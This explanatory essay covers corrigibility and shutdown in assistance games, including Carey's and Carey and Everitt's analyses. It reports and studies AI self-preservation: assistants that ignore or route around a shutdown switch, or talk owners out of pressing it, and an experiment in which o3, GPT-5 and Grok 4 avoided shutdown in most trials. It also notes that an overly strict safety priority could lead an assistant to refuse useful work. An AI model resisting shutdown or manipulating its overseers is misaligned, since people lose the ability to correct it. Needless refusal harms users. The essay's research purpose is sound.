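Training gives a general-purpose language model some expectations about how people choose, even though nobody writes down a human model for it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, measured these expectations by asking language models to predict people's choices and to infer preferences from choices.

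For the predictions, they used 9,831 choices between pairs of gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each one. The table gives the results when the models reasoned step by step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Predictions by | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the gamble of higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
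| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

The two GPT-4 models predicted that people would almost always choose the gamble with the higher expected value, but people's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that gamble. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the choices as if it were a participant, the correlation with expected value was 0.90. When asked to predict monkeys' choices, it gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

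Part of the mismatch comes from the format. Each step-by-step prediction named one gamble, while the human data gave the share of people who chose each, so the predictions couldn't reflect noise in people's choices. But the pattern was similar when Liu and colleagues asked the models to estimate the share directly. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were less rational but still didn't predict people's choices well. An analysis of these answers from GPT-4 Turbo suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

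The second test is closer to what an assistant has to do. It used 47 choices between groups of items, each of which included one target item. Choosing one sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence of liking that sweet than choosing it over one other. The models ranked the 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for the target. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with a ranking by human participants, and about 0.95 with the ranking from a model that assumes Boltzmann errors and applies Bayes' rule. When the items were electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with the human ranking fell to 0.87.

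The people who judged these choices also reasoned much as the Bayesian model does, with a correlation of 0.98 for the sweets. People therefore seem to interpret each other as noisily rational, even though their own choices between gambles depart systematically from rationality. A language model that interprets people the same way will draw conclusions that seem sensible to its users. Liu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether those conclusions are right, because it didn't independently measure what the person making the choices liked.

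An assistant that overestimated people's rationality would defer too readily and read too much into each choice. If someone turned down a good but risky plan out of caution, the assistant might conclude that they disliked the plan's goal. These are predictions from the theory, however, and a language model's predictions about gambles don't necessarily determine how it acts when a user tells it to stop.

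Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and later work has had similar results. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, researchers at the Higher School of Economics and the University of Lausanne found that models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated how strategically people think. The researchers used a game in which players choose a number between 0 and 100. In a common version, the player closest to half the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is about 25. Perfectly rational players would all choose 0, so a player who overestimates the others' rationality will choose too low a number and lose.

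A model can also match people's success without making the same mistakes. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), people gathered information almost optimally and lost accuracy mainly when drawing conclusions from it. Eight reasoning models had similar success, but extra reasoning reduced their losses from drawing conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and their losses from gathering information by only 3.0. Training on records of human behaviour didn't solve the problem either, since the resulting models performed near chance. A simulated user with the same overall error rate as people may therefore make its errors in different situations.

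### Assistance games with language models

Researchers increasingly use language models in place of people to train and test assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending their approach to chatbots by having one language model play a person with a task that the assistant can't see, and another, which is given the task, score the result. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score. For programming, the score could come from tests hidden from the simulated person, which would give the assistant an incentive to look for bugs that the person had missed.

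In 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR, their question-asking assistant, with simulated users of this kind, and checked those users against human judgement. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases (81%), and with the automatic scores for answer quality in 41 of 57 cases (72%). This agreement is fairly good for comparing systems on average, but less reassuring about corrections, because about one in five of the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer differed from a person's.

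In one version of their task, the user can correct the assistant's answer or accept it and end the conversation. The rules prevent the assistant from continuing after that, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would choose to defer. Other 2026 work on assistance games, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* and work by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, is mainly theoretical.

The choice of simulated user seems to affect what real people think of the assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), 283 people each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with two anonymous assistants side by side. The pairs were drawn from three assistants, an initial version and two trained with different simulated users. Participants' explanations of their choices suggest that training with a learned simulator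 made the assistant more engaging and more attentive to context. The trial was much larger than the one in Minecraft, but it measured how much people liked an assistant's help, not what the assistant did when they objected to it.

### An experiment on stopping the assistant

The trials suggest that an assistant can help people in narrow tasks with a clear goal, even if its model of their mistakes is imperfect. Noisy rationality may be a good enough model when one option is clearly better, and when it fails, the result may only be a wasted movement. People working with the cup-stacking robot, for example, still built their towers, but more slowly. None of these trials measured how often an assistant complied when a person tried to stop it from doing something it was confident about.

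A trial could measure this by giving people a stop button that the assistant can ignore. The Minecraft game would be a good setting. Halfway through, the researchers could change some participants' blueprints without telling the assistant, which by then would be confident about the original house. These participants would have good reason to press the button. Others would keep the same blueprint but work under time pressure, so more of their presses would be mistakes. A third group could face risky choices like the one about the towers, so they would sometimes press out of caution.

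Each participant would work with several assistants, including one that always obeys, one that assumes users are noisily rational and one that uses a human model learned from recordings. Some of the assistant's actions would have to be irreversible, such as demolishing part of an existing building, because otherwise ignoring the button would do little harm.

The researchers would need to report justified and mistaken presses separately. Suppose people press the button 100 times, and 90 of the presses are mistakes. With the payoffs from the refrigerator example, an assistant that ignores every press gains 180 points from good plans and loses 30 from bad ones. It finishes 150 points ahead of an obedient assistant, even though it ignored all ten justified presses. A measure of average performance, such as the number of actions needed to finish a house, would make it look better than the obedient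 one.

The theory predicts that an assistant will defer less as it learns more, so a trial that tested the button only in the first few minutes could miss the problem. The researchers could also compare each assistant's estimate of how often people press by mistake with the actual rate. This would help show whether an assistant that ignored a justified press had misjudged the person or been too sure of the blueprint.

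Such a trial would have to be larger than the one with 16 people. If each of them pressed the button once and the assistant obeyed every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 17%, with 95% confidence. The researchers would need about 300 justified presses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens once in 100 such presses. An easier first step would be to count how often an assistant in the existing game puts back a block that its partner has just removed.

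## Keeping the assistant correctable when the human model may be wrong

An assistant can model exactly how often its owner presses the off switch by mistake and still ignore a justified press because another part of its model is wrong. A better account of human error won't fix that. Designers may therefore want a switch that works even when the assistant reasons incorrectly about its owner.

### A sign error that no order can correct

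*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which even a perfectly rational human can't correct the assistant. The assistant can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value the risky action has. The human orders one of the two actions, and the assistant then does whatever it thinks best. It assumes that the human gives the right order more than 99% of the time.

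There is also a 10% chance that a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty assistant calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1. Even if it learns θ perfectly from the human's orders, it will take the risky action every time. In the 5% of cases where the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. These cases lower the average payoff by 2.5, and the payoff in every other case is at most 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

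Now suppose the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the assistant has started on the risky action. The faulty assistant still carries on, because it expects at least 2 from doing so and can only interpret the order as one of the human's rare mistakes. It is uncertain about θ but certain that its plan is good, and only doubt about the plan would give it a reason to stop.

With Carey's numbers, the average payoff is about −1 even if the human always gives the best order. It would be positive if the chance of a sign error were below about 6%, but a faulty assistant would still ignore the switch, however rare the fault. Carey adds that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar failures.

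The test for missing reward features, described earlier, could miss errors like these. Carey imagines an assistant that can't tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it means to do either. While the human keeps ordering the good action, the assistant's predictions look perfect, so it passes the test. From then on, it performs the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the assistant will never shut down.

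### A shutdown rule that needs fewer assumptions

The programmers could instead hard-code the assistant to shut down when told and let it reason about its other decisions. The human can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the assistant starts on the risky one. The payoff is 1 if the assistant works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. A human who gave the best order in every case would average 1.45.

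Carey argues that people need a shutdown button for the occasions when every other assurance has failed. Its working shouldn't depend on programmers having made no serious mistake in the prior, the reward function or the list of possible actions. Carey therefore proposes a small, simple shutdown module, with code that people could ideally verify rigorously. The rest of the system would have to meet three requirements, even if much of it was misspecified:

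- the module can override the system's actions;
- the system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module;
- the system has some small incentive to keep it.

Hard-coding alone meets only the first requirement. If the faulty assistant can reach the same outcome by a route on which the switch doesn't work, it will take that route, because the human might otherwise shut it down by mistake. The game's average payoff is then negative again.

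Rewarding the assistant for shutting down doesn't solve this. A reward large enough to make a faulty assistant shut down also makes a working one shut down without doing anything useful. Another method, utility indifference, gives the assistant the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. In Carey's version, the assistant leaves the switch alone if avoiding it has even a slight disadvantage, but avoids it if it could gain slightly by reusing the switch's parts. Carey thinks a system could meet all three requirements within an assistance game, but doesn't construct one.

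A penalty for disobedience has a similar weakness. If the owner presses the switch and the assistant is sure the press was a mistake, obeying means losing the plan's whole value. A penalty of 100 will therefore not deter it from continuing a plan it values at 101. As *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* concludes that the penalty for evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than anything at stake in the task.

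*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design of this kind. It proves that maximizing a single reward function can't satisfy five standard criteria for corrigibility across a class of problems. In these problems, the agent can shut down or rewrite its own rewards, and its reward function mistakenly gives some catastrophes a positive score. The proposed agent instead has several reward functions in strict order of priority, with those for safety ahead of the one for the task. Programmers then have to get only the safety functions right.

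### False alarms and missed warnings

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out when an assistance-game agent would shut down at the right times. They call an agent shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever carrying on would be worse for the human, given what the human has observed. They prove that an assistance-game agent is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

1. The agent knows the human's values with certainty when it decides whether to shut down.
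2. The agent's decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The human never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better.
4. The agent knows everything the human has observed.

An owner who accidentally hits the switch while reaching for the light breaks condition 3. Human error also makes condition 1 hard to meet. A limited number of noisy choices can't make an assistant certain of the owner's values, and an unrecognized bias can make it certain of the wrong ones. An incoherent owner may have no single set of values to learn. The other two conditions don't depend on the owner's rationality. If a condition fails, the assistant may still shut down at the right times, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

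Condition 3 rules out false alarms but not missed warnings. An owner who approves everything satisfies it, because an agent that already knows the owner's values can shut itself down without being told.

Carey and Everitt propose an alternative, an agent that follows instructions, which they call shutdown instructable. It must always shut down when told (obedience). It must ensure that the human requests shutdown whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, given the information available (vigilance). Shutting it down must also leave the human no worse off, on average, than some neutral level of utility (caution). Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

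An agent that meets all three requirements never leaves the human below the neutral level on average. The vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever stopping is better, and the agent does. So if the human doesn't ask, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The human may also ask needlessly, but the caution requirement ensures that stopping is harmless.

The two guarantees therefore hold under opposite mistakes. The table applies them to owners from earlier sections, assuming the job has an 80% chance of being worth +2 and is otherwise worth −3.

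| Owner | No needless presses (condition 3) | Vigilant | Average payoff if the assistant waits and obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Yes | Yes | 1.60 |
| Noisy, β = 1 | No | No | 1.38 |
| Always presses | No | Yes | 0.00 |
| Always approves | Yes | No | 1.00 |

Neither guarantee strictly covers the noisy owner, who makes both kinds of mistake. But this owner can become more vigilant by pressing whenever in doubt. An obedient assistant will keep responding to the extra presses, whereas one that reasons about each press may learn that most are false alarms and start to ignore them, including the ones that matter.

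Ensuring vigilance is the hardest requirement. In Carey and Everitt's main example, designers train a chatbot to maximize the time people spend talking to it. It might obey every request to stop but talk people out of making one. *The Veto Variable* points out that even an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare may have reason to do something similar, since making people less likely to override it need not harm anyone.

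Carey and Everitt also examine causal indifference, in which the agent prepares for both possible instructions but ignores its own influence on which one it receives. Such an agent doesn't need to know how often people press the switch by mistake, so a careless human gives it no reason to bypass the switch. But it may still influence the human for other reasons. In one counterexample, manipulating the human is slightly rewarding in itself, so the agent does it, and the human may then fail to give a shutdown order that the agent would have obeyed.

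The definitions of vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function, and an agent that already had this function would need instructions much less. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or penalizing an agent for large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short because their theorem requires the human to be vigilant with certainty. Obedience doesn't depend on the human's values, but designers still have to define shutdown. Cutting the power is not a solution for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other agents.

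### Making the assistant less certain

Designers could also try to preserve deference by making the assistant less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with a variant of the off-switch game in which a designer knows how preferences vary among customers and the assistant receives a noisy signal of what its own customer wants. The designer can make the assistant treat that signal as noisier than it is.

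The assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer, but beyond a certain point it lowered the value the customer received. The loss was larger when the assistant had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that an assistant with no idea what the customer wants can't tell which action to propose. Suppose there are ten possible jobs and the customer wants only one. An assistant that ignores its evidence will propose the right job a tenth of the time. A careful customer will reject the wrong proposals, so the assistant does no harm but rarely does anything useful.

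Giving the assistant extra doubt can lead to only a small loss when there is just one job to consider. For an owner with β = 3, the assistant's incentive to defer, Δ, was −0.10. If the designer makes the assistant act as if the job had a 60% chance of being good instead of 80%, it calculates a Δ of 0.47 and waits. The owner loses 0.10 on average if the assistant's human model is right, but gains 0.60 if the owner is perfectly rational. The extra doubt is worthwhile if there is at least a 15% chance that the owner is perfectly rational. An assistant that had included this chance in its model would have waited without the extra doubt.

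Extra doubt is harder to maintain when the assistant keeps learning. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell noted that an assistant need not run out of things to learn if it allows that preferences may drift. But it may have to expect a lot of change. In the weekly jar example with an owner with β = 1, suppose the assistant thinks the jar might have new contents each week, and that the original odds of 80% to 20% apply to any new contents. After a long run of permissions, it will keep deferring only if it thinks the chance of new contents is at least 37% each week.

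Doubt about θ would not help with Carey's sign error either. The faulty assistant prefers the risky action at both values of θ, so it would carry on however uncertain it was about θ. To stop, it would have to doubt the reward function itself.

Hadfield-Menell and others built an agent with doubts of this kind in *Inverse Reward Design*, which he also discussed on AXRP. A designer writes a reward function for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach pots of gold. The robot later encounters lava. Because the designer never considered lava, the robot treats the reward it was given for lava as unreliable. If it maximizes expected reward, it may still drive across, since lava could as easily be good as bad, but if it gives extra weight to bad possibilities, it goes around.

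Hadfield-Menell found that the second robot worked only after the designers specified a fallback for when it was very uncertain. The robot couldn't work out a fallback itself because it didn't know what was good. Switching off could be one such fallback, but the designers would have to choose it.

### Mistaken, panicking and manipulated humans

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, contrasted "calculated" deference, in which the assistant works out whether to obey, with "uncalculated" deference, in which it obeys even when it thinks the order is a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell replied that some situations need a strict off switch, some a softer one and some none. He favoured calculated deference when designers have a good idea of what matters to the decision. Otherwise, he favoured plain obedience, at least for a long initial period.

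When an owner makes ordinary mistakes, whether the assistant should bypass them or wait and obey depends on whether its confidence is justified. In the earlier example, an assistant that is 98% sure the job is good will bypass an owner with a noise level of β = 1. If such jobs are in fact good less than 92% of the time, a fixed rule of waiting and obeying does better than bypassing the owner. An overconfident assistant can't discover this by repeating the same calculation.

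A panicking human may press the switch for reasons unrelated to the plan. Always obeying such orders is most harmful when stopping is itself dangerous, as when a frightened toddler can halt a car on the freeway. Hadfield-Menell also gives the example of a distracted adult who has to take over a self-driving car and may do worse than the car's best guess. But a passenger may also be frightened because they have seen something the car missed, and a car that dismisses every frightened order as noise will ignore that passenger too. If the car instead pulled over at the next safe place, it would reduce the harm from a baseless order and still respond to a justified one.

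Manipulation can defeat either approach. A rule about obeying shutdown orders doesn't help if the assistant has talked its owner out of giving one. Reasoned deference can also give the assistant a reason to manipulate. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a human wants one of three options, and the assistant can manipulate the human before asking which. It thinks it knows how this will distort the answer, so it expects to recover the true preference. If its model is right, the human gets more than 2/3 on average, but if its model is wrong, the human gets −2/3. An assistant that asks without manipulating and follows the answer gets the human 2/3 in both cases.

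Someone else may also manipulate the owner or steal the controls. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. A rule that covers only orders to stop limits the damage an attacker can do. They could use it to keep the household assistant from clearing out the refrigerator, but not to make it throw out the sourdough starter.

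### Tying the rule to circumstances

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an agent should honour shutdown requests, and not try to prevent them, in specified circumstances, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. For arguments about existential risk, these are circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad also drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause people to request shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to disaster perhaps should encourage such requests.

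This describes what designers should achieve, but it would be a poor rule for an assistant to apply by itself. Carey's faulty assistant calculates that it is about to earn a reward of 54, so it would conclude that a rule about disasters didn't apply. Designers would do better to base the rule on circumstances that someone can check without the assistant's reward function, such as who gave the order and whether the machine can stop safely.

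Thorstad is more optimistic about reasoned deference, arguing that a request to shut down is credible evidence that continuing could be catastrophic. Many agents that receive such a request should therefore want to comply, even if they would otherwise have preferred to continue. Thorstad considers this the lesson of assistance games. The argument works for an agent that is roughly right about what people consider a catastrophe and takes their warnings seriously, but it doesn't cover one that has human preferences backwards or attributes the warning to human error.

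Some evidence suggests that telling a model to obey can make it less likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over any other reduced its rate to 2%.

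Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so unclear instructions were probably part of the problem. Nothing serious was at stake in these tasks, and the models had to interpret the rule themselves, whereas Carey's module would override the system from outside.

### The case against a rigid rule

Defenders of pure assistance reply that a fixed rule loses value, since an assistant with a correct model disobeys only when disobeying is better for its owner on average. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that an assistant wouldn't need an off switch if its designers had set up the inference correctly and it had truly resolved its uncertainty.

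One way to prevent shutdown resistance is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, but this can greatly reduce performance. In Thorstad's example, an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent trained this way chooses between the two lengths at random, even if the longer run would let it collect a thousand times as many coins. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also notes that this method can reduce performance. It proposes changing the agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates, and says this works for any goal, whereas the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to maximize human utility.

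The rule can also be wrong if its designers define shutdown badly or give authority to the wrong person. And if making disobedience as unlikely as possible takes strict priority over everything else, an assistant may refuse useful work because doing it would slightly increase the chance that the switch will fail.

These are good reasons to keep the rule narrow, but it is still less fragile than the reasoning it would replace. Engineers can test whether a machine stops safely when an authorized person presses a button, but they have no comparable test for whether a prior over everything a person might want has left something out. Hadfield-Menell himself thinks it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimizers in the limit.

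An assistant could follow a narrow stopping rule and still use an assistance game to decide what to propose and when to ask.
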